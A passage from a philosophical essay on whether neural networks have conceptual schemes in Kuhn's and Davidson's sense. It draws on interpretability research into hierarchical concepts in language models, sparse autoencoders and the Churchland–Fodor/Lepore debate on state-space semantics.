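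Rivera-Novoa nevertheless defends Davidson. An interpreter needs a theory that connects each foreign sentence with a condition stated in her own language. The statement of the condition must translate the foreign sentence, because a connection can be correct without giving a translation, as the example of snow and grass shows. Assuming at the outset which sentences translate which would be circular, so Davidson places empirical constraints on the theory and argues that the translations will be right if the theory meets them. Rivera-Novoa concludes that correct interpretation also produces translations, and that Kuhn can't separate the two without finding a fault in Davidson's method.

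This is a good reply to anyone who thinks interpretation has nothing to do with translation, but it is less effective on the example of planets. Suppose the interpreter has to state when the Ptolemaic sentence "planets travel around the earth" is true. She could name the seven bodies on the old list and write that the sentence is true if and only if they all travel around the earth. That condition is right, and Davidson could accept it as a translation, but Kuhn would object, as before, that a list is not a kind term. She could instead learn the old word and use it in her own statement, but then she has added to her language, which Kuhn does not count as translating.

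Rivera-Novoa thinks Kuhn was wrong to demand that a translation preserve intensional aspects, roughly the sense of a word as well as what it refers to. He also thinks incommensurability would be superfluous on a milder view that Sankey proposed in 1991, which holds that approximate translation may succeed where exact translation fails. Whether he is right about that depends on what the approximation leaves out. Incommensurability is not very interesting if only the tone of an old book is lost, but a translation that loses the reason astronomers had for grouping seven bodies together is missing something important, even if we still call it a translation.

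### Schemes that are not languages

Wang (2009), in *On Davidson’s Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, objects to the first step of Davidson's argument, which identifies schemes with languages. He thinks Davidson inherited from Quine the idea that a scheme is a language together with the sentences its speakers hold true. Wang finds it absurd to think that all speakers of Chinese share one belief system because of their language. He also argues that a scheme determines which sentences are candidates for truth or falsity, as Kuhn's taxonomies do, and cannot itself be true. *In defence of a Dogma* (Ratio, 2004) also objects to the step from languages to schemes. It argues that Davidson equivocates when he moves from the claim that there are no untranslatable languages to the conclusion that there are no alternative schemes.

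Wang then uses his account of Kuhn to argue against the principle of charity. On that account, rival theories disagree about which sentences are either true or false. He imagines a traditional Chinese physician who says that too much yin in the spleen makes it painful. Yin is one of two principles that, in this tradition, must be in balance for good health. Wang claims that a Western physician would not call the statement false, because she would not understand what it asserted. If the central sentences of a scheme have no truth value for us, we can't begin by assuming that most of them are true, so the principle of charity would fail.

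The objection to identifying schemes with languages seems right, at least as a defence of Kuhn, who thought that animals have schemes too. It also matters for networks, because if a scheme had to be a language, a network that sorted photographs and produced no sentences could not have one, however it sorted them.

The argument about truth values is weaker. Many Western physicians would say that the claim about yin is false. And charity doesn't require the interpreter to begin with the sentences that puzzle her most. The Chinese physician also says that the patient is in pain, that he slept badly and that it is raining. The interpreter can agree with all of this and work from there towards "yin". Wang has shown that untranslatability is not what makes two schemes different, but not that an interpreter could do without a background of agreement.

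### Pixels and tokens as content

In a neural network, we seem able to point to both the scheme and the content. An image network receives numbers that record the colour or brightness of each pixel, and a language model receives numbers that stand for tokens. Training produces a mapping from these inputs to activation vectors. Engineers can give two networks identical input and compare what each does with it, so the input seems to be the neutral content that Davidson thought nobody could specify.

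There are four possible pictures with two pixels, each black or white. One network groups them by the left pixel and another by the right. The groups cut across each other, so the networks literally organise the same content differently. But the pictures were already separate things before either network sorted them, like the shirts in Davidson's closet. We can also describe both ways of sorting in one short sentence, so neither is untranslatable.

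The network's input is also already described in our terms. People decided how to divide an image into pixels. Before training a language model, developers usually fix its tokeniser, the program that determines whether "planets" is one token or two. Wang discusses a remark by the philosopher Richard Rorty that makes the difficulty more general. Rorty says that once we think of a scheme's content as stimuli acting on sense organs, we are already inside a particular theory of how the world is. Describing a network's input as voltages in a camera sensor is therefore no more neutral than describing a person's as light on a retina.

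Rorty saw this as a problem because he thought the content had to lie outside all theories. Wang replies that rival schemes need shared content, but that it need not be neutral. He suggests that the content is ordinary experience of trees, rivers and other people, already shaped by basic concepts such as that of a lasting object. For example, people in two cultures may see the same colour samples in much the same way but sort them into different colours. Both groups share the samples, even though nobody experiences them without concepts.

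Wang's reply works well for networks. To compare two networks, researchers need a description that covers the inputs to both, and that description can be the researchers' own. This makes the dualism harmless but also much less exciting, because all the comparisons take place in our vocabulary and don't require a reality that nobody can describe.

Even this common content is sometimes hard to find. Two language models with different tokenisers receive different rows of numbers for the same sentence. A network trained on photographs and one trained on captions may have no inputs in common. Researchers can pair a photograph of a swan with the caption "a swan on a lake" only because they know that both are about a swan. In that case the networks share the swan itself, one of the familiar objects that Davidson said we are in touch with once we give up the dualism.

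Networks also fit their evidence in a literal sense. Davidson could equate fit with truth because he was considering all possible evidence, but a network is trained on a finite set of examples, and its loss measures how badly it fits them. The older astronomy model might have a very low loss on the books it was trained on and still output false sentences about the sun, so its fit is not the same as truth. Nor does a good fit show that a network has a scheme, since a table that stored every training example would fit them perfectly without sorting anything into kinds.

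### Can we be charitable to a vector?

Davidson's principle of charity, as he states it, starts from sentences that a speaker holds true. It does not apply to activation vectors, because nobody could accept or deny a vector such as (4, 1), which represented "sun" in the older astronomy model.

Researchers who label features do something similar, though. They see that a feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, and name it after the bridge. They are matching a state of the network with a condition that holds by their own standards, much as the interpreter did with the Spanish sentence about snow. If the feature occasionally responds to a different bridge, they may call this an error instead of concluding that the network has an unfamiliar category of bridges. Like the interpreter, they also have to choose between descriptions, because "large red bridge in California" might fit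 the same examples equally well.

But the researchers have less need of charity. An interpreter has to assume agreement because what a speaker says depends on both his beliefs and what his words mean, and she has to work out both from his sentences. A vector contains no belief that researchers would have to separate out. They can also strengthen or remove a feature and observe how the output changes. Assuming that features match human categories may be convenient, but researchers can drop the assumption and still have something to study.

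Davidson's worry about the unrecognisable language is also less serious for networks. We have little reason to call a string of sounds language if nobody can interpret it, but experiments may show that changing a feature changes the output in a regular way even when nobody can describe the feature. We would then know that the feature did something in the network, although not that it was a kind in Kuhn's sense.

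A language model's sentences seem better suited to charitable interpretation, but it is unclear which of them the model holds true. We might judge by its answers to direct questions, or by the probability it assigns to a sentence, but neither helps much if a prompt can make the same model write as Ptolemy and then as Copernicus. An interpreter needs to know which sentences to treat as sincere, and the principle of charity does not provide that information.

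The later version of charity creates a further difficulty, because to apply it we must work out what we would believe in the speaker's place. A model that takes only text has no surroundings apart from that text, so there are no obvious basic cases like the snow example. A model that also takes images is somewhat easier to interpret. We can give it photographs of streets, some of them snowy, ask what colour each street is, and see whether its answers vary with the photographs.

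### Fazi and Denson on whether there is one world

Fazi and Denson disagree about what Davidson's argument means for language models. According to Fazi, a model has an inner world made up of embeddings and the relations between them, and this world is closed because the model has no direct access to anything outside it. She allows that a model can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare", but points out that it has no memories of childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

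Denson regards this closed world as a conceptual scheme of the kind Davidson attacked. When a chatbot cites a book that does not exist, we can recognise the mistake only because we take most of its other sentences to be about the same books and people we talk about. Denson also doubts that the missing memories matter so much. A model trained on enough poetry and recollections from the Mediterranean coast might connect "mare" with childhood about as well as most English speakers, who did not grow up there either.

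Denson agrees that activation vectors are very unlike human language, but he thinks they aren't a language at all, so we can't have failed to translate them. The electrical and chemical activity in a person's brain isn't a language either, though she couldn't speak without it. We interpret the model's output, and we can do so without supposing that the model believes anything, because the people who wrote its training text had beliefs about the world. Training breaks the link between a particular belief and a particular sentence, but in Denson's view those beliefs still shape the output as a whole, so he thinks the output is mostly about our world.

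Fazi replies that Davidson misdescribes incommensurability, which Kuhn took to be local and compatible with comparison. She applies the notion to human thought and the abstractions of a neural network, which she says have no common measure because they arise in such different ways. She considers comparing them difficult but necessary, and does not take the lack of a common measure to rule it out.

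She also explains the imaginary book differently. The model produced a likely continuation of the text, as it does when the book is real, so the error exists only for the human reader. People and machines share tokens, but not necessarily meanings. She compares machines to visitors from another planet, who would still have their own world after arriving in ours, even if both sides tried to build a space for cooperation. On this view there are three worlds: the machine's, the human one and a shared one. She doesn't treat translation between them as the central question because, like Kuhn's defenders, she denies that understanding is the same as translating.

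Denson has the better argument about the sentences. Fazi suggests that, from the model's own perspective, its outputs are true if they cohere with its internal representations. But the training loss compares the model's predictions with words that people wrote, so there is an external standard from the beginning. If the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Lyon", it departs from nearly all the relevant text as well as from a reader's expectations.

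Fazi can answer that the loss depends only on the tokens, and that two networks might produce the same tokens from very different internal organisations. This is correct and is the best reason to resist Denson's conclusion. Davidson's argument is about languages, so if vectors are not a language, as Denson himself says, the argument can't establish that their organisation resembles ours. But it doesn't follow that the vectors make up a world. Fazi's case depends on their having a coherent structure, and Othello-GPT's conflicting local rules show that a network can perform well without much coherence. Someone would have to examine the networks to find out how coherent their vectors are, and neither side does so.

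### Total and local mismatch

A conceptual scheme with no connection to ours would be as hard to identify in a network as in a speaker, even though we can measure everything the network does. An untrained network with random weights still turns every photograph into a vector, and the resulting clusters may have nothing to do with any category we know. We would have no more reason to call this an alien scheme than to call it noise. We would have a better reason if the network turned out to be good at something, such as predicting the next frame of a film, but then we could describe what it predicted, and its way of sorting would have some connection with ours.

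Researchers could, however, look for a local mismatch. With the two astronomy models, they would first check whether both group stars, months and instruments in the same way. If nothing else matched, there would be little reason to think that the models' clusters for "planet" were about the same subject. If the other groupings did match, the researchers could check whether the two "planet" clusters cut across each other.

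They could then try to teach the older model the modern kind under a new name, such as "sun-circler", and test it on new sentences. The model might learn the new word and keep using "planet" with all the old expectations. In that case the kinds can coexist, and the older model was only missing a word. Or it might lose the old kind while learning the new one, or manage to use both only when the text made clear which astronomer was speaking. Either result would be evidence for the kind of mismatch Kuhn described. Davidson could still call it a difference of belief, but that would not change how the model sorted the sun, Mars and the earth.

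## Do trained networks sort the world into kinds as Kuhn's account requires?

Two networks can have conflicting taxonomies only if each has a taxonomy. So before comparing networks, we need to know whether a single network meets the first three of Kuhn's conditions. Those conditions are that its kinds exclude or contain one another, depend on one another, and support expectations about new cases.

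An image classifier is the easiest network to check, but it provides the least evidence. Suppose its last layer scores the labels "swan", "goose" and "duck", and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the probability of "swan" rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the other two must share the remaining 0.2, so no bird can have a probability near one for both "swan" and "goose". But the designers chose the labels and the formula, and the labels would have been just as exclusive if the designers had assigned them to the photographs at random.

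Language models are a better test because nobody labels their original training text. They use the same formula, but it divides the probability among tokens rather than kinds. After "The animal in the photograph is a", the words "dog" and "mammal" compete for probability, although every dog is a mammal. If a model treats dogs as mammals and as different from cats, it must have learned this from the text.

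### Nested kinds as perpendicular directions

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for nested kinds in the last layer of Gemma-2B, a small language model. This layer has a vector, called an unembedding, for every token in the vocabulary. The model scores a token as the next word by taking the dot product of its unembedding and the current activation vector, which means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the results.

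Park and colleagues reason that adding a vector for *animal* to the activation vector should make animal words more probable without favouring birds over mammals. They prove that if such vectors exist, the *animal* vector must be perpendicular to the difference between *bird* and *animal*. Suppose *animal* is (2, 0, 0), *bird* is (2, 1, 0) and *mammal* is (2, 0, 1). Subtracting *animal* from *bird* leaves (0, 1, 0), whose dot product with *animal* is zero, so the two are perpendicular. The vector for each narrower kind is its parent's vector plus a component specific to that kind.

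The researchers took the kinds in their experiment from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used 593 noun kinds and 364 verb kinds, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each kind from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest, using a measure that should be 1 for members and 0 for other words. For the noun kinds, the averages were close to these values. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out members also scored near 0.

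They also calculated the effect of adding the direction from *plant* to *animal* to the activation vector. On average, the log odds of an animal word over a plant word rose by 5.1, while the log odds of a reptile word over a mammal word fell by only 0.06. The change varied a good deal between individual pairs of reptile and mammal words, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. It reports similar patterns for the opposites joy and sadness, for categories of random objects, and for untrained unembeddings. It attributes these patterns to whitening, a preliminary step that rescales the space so that the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in every direction. Whitening pushes the vectors towards being perpendicular, and vectors in high-dimensional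 spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of only 1/√2048, or about 0.02.

The critics give an example with six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. In it, *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs", and *a* is also a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. With the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the vector for *blegg* is the average of its three members, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the vector for *lant* is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting *blegg* from *lant* gives (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), whose dot product with *blegg* is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so this made-up hierarchy passes the test.

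The version Park and colleagues published in 2025 includes controls that address part of this. When they replaced the parent kind with a randomly chosen one, the cosine was far from zero, so high dimension can't be the whole explanation. If two vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose cosine with the subtracted one is about −0.7.

Shuffling the unembeddings, however, left the pattern intact, which supports the critics. Nesting the list of bird words inside the list of animal words is enough to produce it. The researchers therefore drew a separate 70% sample for each kind, so that the lists were no longer nested. The real unembeddings still gave cosines near zero, but the shuffled ones now gave about −0.2. This is the most convincing result in the dispute, and it suggests that Gemma's vectors for bird words, unlike the bleggs, share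 something with its vectors for other animal words.

There is much less evidence that the kinds exclude each other. On the same theory, two concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a sentence and the sex of the person it describes, also have perpendicular directions, so a right angle doesn't distinguish a nested kind from one that cuts across the others. A network could have a direction for "lives in water" alongside those for *mammal* and *fish*, and a dolphin could score highly on both "lives in water" and *mammal*. The kinds also came from WordNet, and other groupings, such as pets, pests and livestock, might have worked just as well.

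Even the right angles depend on a choice of coordinates. If we add each point's second coordinate to its first, the perpendicular vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) become (2, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Park and colleagues note that such a change leaves the model's output the same if the activation vectors change to match. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about a representation should therefore specify which changes count as redescription. If every reversible linear change counts, angles and distances are not facts about the representation, but whether one subspace lies inside another still is. This suits Kuhn's account fairly well, because he cared about the structure of the kinds and let people differ in how they recognise them.

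### Categories in the middle layers

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the middle layers of four models from the Llama and Qwen families. They included names that span several tokens, which the method for the last layer cannot handle. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the activation vector of an item ("Osaka") to that of its parent ("Japan"). They then inverted the map to get a typical direction for each parent's members, and assigned each new item to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the item's activation vector.

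They tested the maps on branches left out of training. For example, they fitted the maps for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Accuracy ranged from 0.53 for research topics in one model to 0.98 for organisations in another, and was between 0.75 and 0.90 for organisms. They also tried to change the models' predictions by subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's. For organisms, this worked in 65% of cases in the smallest model but only 12% in the largest. So the directions often carry the information, but it is less clear how much the largest model relies on them.

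Some of the errors bear directly on nesting. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly put the dolphin among the cetaceans, which include whales, and then put it under fish. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in India and also in Eastern Asia. No coherent taxonomy could include both placements in either case. Yet the researchers had kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice test, so the model apparently answered correctly where the method went wrong. The method also had to choose one parent for each item, so it could not have found overlapping kinds even if the model had them.

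*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' groups match the ones people use. The study took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how good an example of its category each item was. It extracted the items' embeddings from more than 40 language models and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters.

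They scored how well these clusters matched the human categories, with about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The embeddings of isolated words averaged about 0.45, and the best middle layers reached about 0.55. BERT-large, a fairly small older model, scored 0.60, as high as models a hundred times its size. Older word embeddings did about as well as modern models. The agreement is above chance, but many items still ended up in the wrong cluster. K-means puts every item in exactly one cluster, so the exclusivity again comes from the method.

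The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a bat, which the list of birds includes as a very poor example. For most models, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the similarity of the embeddings was below 0.2. This matters less for Kuhn's account than it might seem, because two people can agree on which birds at the zoo are swans while disagreeing about which swan is the most typical.

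Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress their categories more efficiently than people do, at the expense of nuance. They measure efficiency by adding two quantities, and a lower total counts as more efficient. The first is how much we learn from an item's category about which item it is. If we divide eight items into two groups of four, for example, learning an item's group reduces the possibilities from eight to four, which is one bit of information. The second is how widely the items in each category are spread in the embedding space.

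But k-means chooses its clusters to reduce this spread, whereas people formed their categories without reference to the model's embeddings, so the human categories were unlikely to score better on that measure. The result is weak evidence that people and models sort things for different purposes, although they may well do so.

### Learning broad distinctions first

Kuhn's second condition is that kinds depend on their neighbours. Simple geometry can meet this condition. Suppose a system sorts birds by a single measurement and assigns each bird to the kind with the nearest centre. If the centres for swans, geese and ducks are at 0, 4 and 10, the boundary between swans and geese is at 2. Without the geese, the boundary between swans and ducks is at 5, so the system now classes birds between 2 and 5 as swans. Any method that assigns things to the nearest centre, including k-means, has this property.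 It would be more interesting if networks learned kinds together, as the boy at the zoo did.

The classic mathematical treatment of how networks acquire categories is *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Development in Deep Neural Networks*, by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019). It deals with deep linear networks, in which each neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged. With two layers of weights, the output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Imagine training such a network to produce the properties of four living things:

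| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| has wings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| has fins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition rewrites a table like this as a sum of simpler patterns. Each pattern combines a set of weights on the items with a set of weights on the properties, and has a strength called its singular value. One pattern gives all four items the same sign. Another gives +1 to the animals and −1 to the plants. A third distinguishes the canary from the salmon, and a fourth distinguishes the oak from the rose.

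We can calculate the strengths by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties, and shares two with the salmon and one with each plant. For the contrast between animals and plants, we add the numbers for the animals and subtract those for the plants, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The singular value is the square root of this, about 1.7. For the contrast between the canary and the salmon, 3 − 2 = 1, so the singular value is 1. For the pattern common to all four, 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so the singular value is √7, or about 2.6.

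If the weights start out small and the network sees each item equally often, it learns each pattern separately. A pattern's strength *a* grows at a rate proportional to *a*(*s* − *a*), where *s* is the pattern's singular value. Growth is slow while *a* is tiny, then rapid, and stops when *a* reaches *s*. Learning a pattern takes time roughly proportional to 1/*s*. The network learns broad distinctions first because more properties depend on them, so it learns to separate animals from plants in about 60% of the time it takes to separate the canary from the salmon.

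This is a little like learning a taxonomy, since the patterns come from the whole table and a single one can affect every animal and plant. But the patterns aren't interdependent in Kuhn's sense, because once we have the table, they don't interact, and learning to tell the canary from the salmon doesn't change how the network treats the oak and the rose.

Suppose we add a Venus flytrap, which grows, has roots, moves and has a property of its own. It shares two properties with each of the other four items, so its score on the contrast between animals and plants is 2 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 0. The contrast keeps the same form and strength. In Kuhn's example, people who met the platypus had to redesign part of their taxonomy, but this network can place the flytrap halfway between animals and plants on the existing contrast. Networks with nonlinear steps may behave differently. A direct test would be to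 train two such networks on the same birds, except that only one training set includes geese, and compare where each network draws the boundary of "swan".

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar order without any table of properties. They start from how often two words occur near each other, compared with how often they would by chance given each word's frequency. On average, this measure falls roughly exponentially as the words get further apart in WordNet. *Bird* and *fish* are two steps apart, through *animal*, while *bird* and *tree* are four. On their fitted curve, the value for *bird* and *fish* is about twelve times that for *bird* and *tree*.

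They then prove that, in a regular tree where nearness alone determines this measure, the strongest contrasts separate the broadest branches. In their example, one contrast separates plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They test this prediction on many sets of fifteen words from WordNet. Both simple word embeddings and Gemma's unembeddings match the predicted contrasts much better than shuffled vectors do. Their model also reproduces the nearly perpendicular directions that Park and colleagues found.

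So a model may not need a special mechanism for hierarchy. People who write about birds also tend to write about fish and animals, and a network that picks up these habits will have a roughly hierarchical geometry. This gives some support for locating the taxonomy in the community of writers. However, Nava and Wyart left out candidate words with several senses, because each word needed one definite place in the tree. That is reasonable for their purposes, but Kuhn was interested in words like "planet", whose place in the taxonomy changed.

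### Predicting orbits without Newton's force

The third condition, projection to new cases, requires more than putting an unfamiliar bird word with the other birds, as Gemma's geometry may do.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, come closer to testing this with a method they call an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a network's tendency to extend a few examples in one way instead of another. The researchers choose a "world model", a set of possible states of some system, and make many small artificial datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state. They then fit the network to each dataset separately and look at how it extends the answers to inputs it was not given.

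In a board game, for example, two sequences of moves may lead to the same position. A network that organises games by position should treat the two sequences alike in every new task, even one that doesn't involve choosing a move. If it treats them differently, it has probably been relying on something other than position, even if its moves are good.

Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to a network trained on the orbits of planets. The network predicted the planets' positions well, but when they then trained it to output the forces acting on the planets, its outputs did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas they found to fit those outputs made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned shortcuts for particular tasks rather than Newtonian mechanics.

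Kuhn thought that people learn some kind terms together with laws. A physics student learns what "force" and "mass" mean by solving problems with the law that force equals mass times acceleration, and she then expects the law to hold for pendulums and moons she hasn't yet studied. The orbit network could continue a planet's path but had not learned a comparable law about forces, so it had probably not acquired Newton's kinds.

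The network might still have had non-Newtonian kinds. Ptolemy predicted the positions of planets without Newton's notion of force, and he clearly had a taxonomy. A network with his categories would fail a probe for Newtonian mechanics, because the probe can only test for a world model that the researchers have already thought of. The formulas' inconsistency from one sample to another is therefore stronger evidence against the network having kinds than their difference from Newton's. A follower of Ptolemy would have had the same wrong expectations about every planet. However, the network was trained only on positions, and a model trained on physics textbooks might do better.

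### Do sparse autoencoders find a network's kinds?

The studies of hierarchy began with categories that people already had. Another approach is to let a program find the features and then see whether they form a taxonomy. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activation vectors of the network being studied.

The encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a list of numbers, usually with many more entries than *h*, and sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by the direction assigned to it and adds the results to approximate *h*. Training penalises the squared distance between *h* and the approximation and, in the standard version, the sum of the numbers in the list. The second penalty is meant to make the autoencoder describe each activation with only a few features.

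The resulting features are graded and overlapping. A sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge may activate features for bridges, San Francisco and the colour orange, each to a different degree. This resembles a list of properties more than a taxonomy. The grading may not be a serious problem, because people also treat some birds as better examples of birds than others, but the overlap matters more. To show that the features form a taxonomy, researchers would have to find contrast sets among them.

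The penalty on the list can also break up a hierarchy that the vectors contain. Take the earlier vectors, with *animal* at (2, 0, 0) and *bird* at (2, 1, 0). An autoencoder could describe a bird with two features, one for animals in the direction (1, 0, 0) and one for what is special to birds in the direction (0, 1, 0). The values would be 2 and 1, for a penalty of 3. Or it could use a single feature pointing at *bird*, with a lower penalty of √5, or about 2.2. But then the "animal" feature may not respond to birds at all, even though birds are animals. Researchers call this absorption. Park and colleagues likewise warn that separate features for *animal*, *mammal* and *bird* would point in similar directions and be hard to disentangle.

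In feature splitting, a longer list of features replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A feature for birds might split into features for songbirds, seabirds and poultry. Splitting alone is compatible with a taxonomy, since Kuhn's kinds may contain smaller kinds. But if the longer list divides things on a different basis, for instance into birds in recipes and birds in nature writing, the two lists cut across each other, and we cannot tell from the network how long the list should be.

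Beckmann and Queloz mention both problems in a survey of doubts about sparse autoencoders, along with features that fail to generalise or merely reflect statistical artefacts. They add that researchers are already proposing remedies. More generally, Yao and colleagues point out that we can mix the features together and adjust their values to match without changing the reconstruction. The preference for short descriptions rules out many of these alternatives, but generally not all of them. For now, it seems safer to treat a list of features as one useful description of a network's activations than as the kinds the network has.

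If the features don't form a taxonomy, the result is also inconclusive, because the network may lack one or the autoencoder may have broken it up.

### A taxonomy in use

Someone who thinks networks have taxonomies could reply that these arguments rely on the wrong kind of evidence. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, argue that whether a network has concepts depends on what it does and why, not on whether it stores them as vectors or as symbols. Similarly, we can tell whether a botanist distinguishes mosses from ferns by watching her sort plants, without examining her brain.

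Lovering and Pavlick's own experiment used artificial images in 18 classes, each defined by one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. They tested whether image networks responded to these properties, treated a property as the same in different classes, and kept the other properties when the researchers removed one from the activations. The networks did well on these tests, but removing a property did not change their answers in the expected way. Lovering and Pavlick think better tools for removing properties might change this result.

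Lovering and Pavlick's tests follow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria for concepts that combine freely. Every shape can occur with every layout, so losing one property should not affect the others. Kuhn's second condition requires almost the opposite, that changing one kind should affect its neighbours. A network could therefore pass all of these tests without having a taxonomy in Kuhn's sense. But Lovering and Pavlick's approach can also be applied to Kuhn's kinds, and it is useful in cases like the dolphin. If a model answers that dolphins are mammals while a linear map puts them under fish, the model's answers are the better guide to how it classifies dolphins.

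Researchers could test whether a language model uses a taxonomy by telling it only that an invented animal, the morv, is a reptile. They could then ask whether a morv is also a mammal, whether it has scales and how it reproduces. If the model answers that a morv is not a mammal, has scales and lays eggs, it has treated reptiles as a kind that excludes mammals and projected that kind to a new case. Next they could add that morvs feed their young on milk. A model with a list of independent properties could add this one to the list, but a model with a taxonomy should have trouble classifying the morv, and might change its other answers about reptiles and mammals.

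Most current chatbots could probably answer the first set of questions correctly. That is decent evidence that their use of ordinary animal words meets the first and third conditions, and better evidence than any angle between vectors. The milk is a harder test. The model has read about the platypus, so it may repeat what people wrote about it instead of revising its own kinds. Researchers would need to use invented kinds with unfamiliar rules and check that rewording the questions didn't change the answers.

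## Can two networks with different units share a concept?

Two networks might each sort the world into kinds without having any kinds in common. To find out whether they share any, we would have to match states of one network with states of the other, even though the networks may have different numbers of neurons and different weights. Philosophers argued for much of the 1990s about whether this is possible. The argument began with Paul Churchland, a philosopher of mind who wanted to explain meaning in terms of how neural networks work.

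### Concepts as positions

Churchland proposed that a concept is a point or region in the representation space of a network or a brain, and that two concepts are similar if they lie close together. His critics named this theory state-space semantics. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) discusses his example of a space for faces. Every face that a person can recognise has a position in this space, and the dimensions stand for properties such as the width of the nose. Two faces should look alike to that person if their positions are close. Churchland thought the human version of this space probably has at least twenty dimensions.

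Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list some evidence for the theory that concepts are positions in a space. People largely agree about which things are similar, recognise a word faster if they have just seen a related one, and treat some members of a category as better examples than others. But other theories predict much of this too. Fodor and Lepore point out that an older theory treats concepts as bundles of features, so that concepts are more alike the more features they share.

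### The Fodor–Lepore objection

Fodor and Lepore first attacked Churchland's theory in their 1992 book *Holism*. The theory explained similarity between concepts in the same space. But to compare two people's concepts, we first have to know that they have the same space, and two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. The position (4, 1) does not exist in a three-dimensional space, and in a different two-dimensional space it may stand for something else.

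If the dimensions are neurons, no two brains or networks will have the same ones. Fodor and Lepore allowed that two identical networks would share their concepts, but they thought that nothing less would be enough and that no two networks would ever be identical in practice. Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, stresses that their objection was not about how hard it is to measure similarity.

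Churchland could say instead that two dimensions are the same if they represent the same property. For example, the fourth neuron in one network and the ninth in another might both represent nose width. But then we need to know when two neurons represent the same thing, and the theory was supposed to tell us that. Fodor and Lepore called this "the old semantic identity problem" in a new form.

Fodor and Lepore later added that the dimensions must get their content from somewhere. If the concept *dog* gets its content from its position along certain dimensions, those dimensions can't get theirs from their relation to *dog*. They might get it from their positions in another space, but then the dimensions of that space would need content too. The regress would stop if the basic dimensions were all sensory, like brightness or pitch. Fodor and Lepore reject this as an implausible return to empiricism,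 the view that all concepts come from the senses.

Fodor and Lepore also raised the problem of collateral information, which is whatever someone believes about a thing beyond what she needs to have the concept of it. Suppose one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara, and the second person's doesn't. Presumably they both have the concept of Nebraska. But to ignore the extra dimension, we need a principle that separates the dimensions that make up a concept from those that only record facts. Fodor and Lepore doubt there is one, for much the same reason that Davidson doubted we can separate differences of meaning from differences of belief.

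People can also share dimensions but weight them differently. In another of Fodor and Lepore's examples, two people agree that being well read is relevant to judging philosophers and engineers. One thinks it matters for philosophers and hardly at all for engineers, while the other thinks the reverse. The theory does not determine how similar this makes their concepts of an engineer.

### Comparing distances

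Churchland replied in 1998 by giving up absolute positions. On his new account, which Calvo Garzón quotes, a point's content depends partly on its position relative to the other contentful points in its space and partly on its causal relations to lasting features of the environment. Two networks then share their concepts if their points have the same arrangement and matching causal relations, whichever neurons they use.

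Suppose that one network has two neurons in its middle layer, another has three, and both have learned to recognise some birds:

| Bird | Two-neuron network | Three-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| swan | (0, 0) | (0, 4, 5) |
| goose | (3, 0) | (2.88, 1.84, 9.8) |
| duck | (0, 4) | (5.12, 0.16, 0.2) |

In the first network, the swan is at distance 3 from the goose and 4 from the duck, and the goose and the duck are 5 apart. In the second, the distance from the swan to the goose is √(2.88² + 2.16² + 4.8²) = 6, and the other two distances are 8 and 10. No neuron in the second network corresponds to one in the first. The first network has one neuron that responds only to the goose and another that responds only to the duck, whereas every neuron in the second has a different value for each bird. Yet the birds form a triangle of the same shape in both networks, with sides twice as long in the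 second. The larger triangle lies in a tilted plane in three-dimensional space, but we can still compare it directly with the smaller one.

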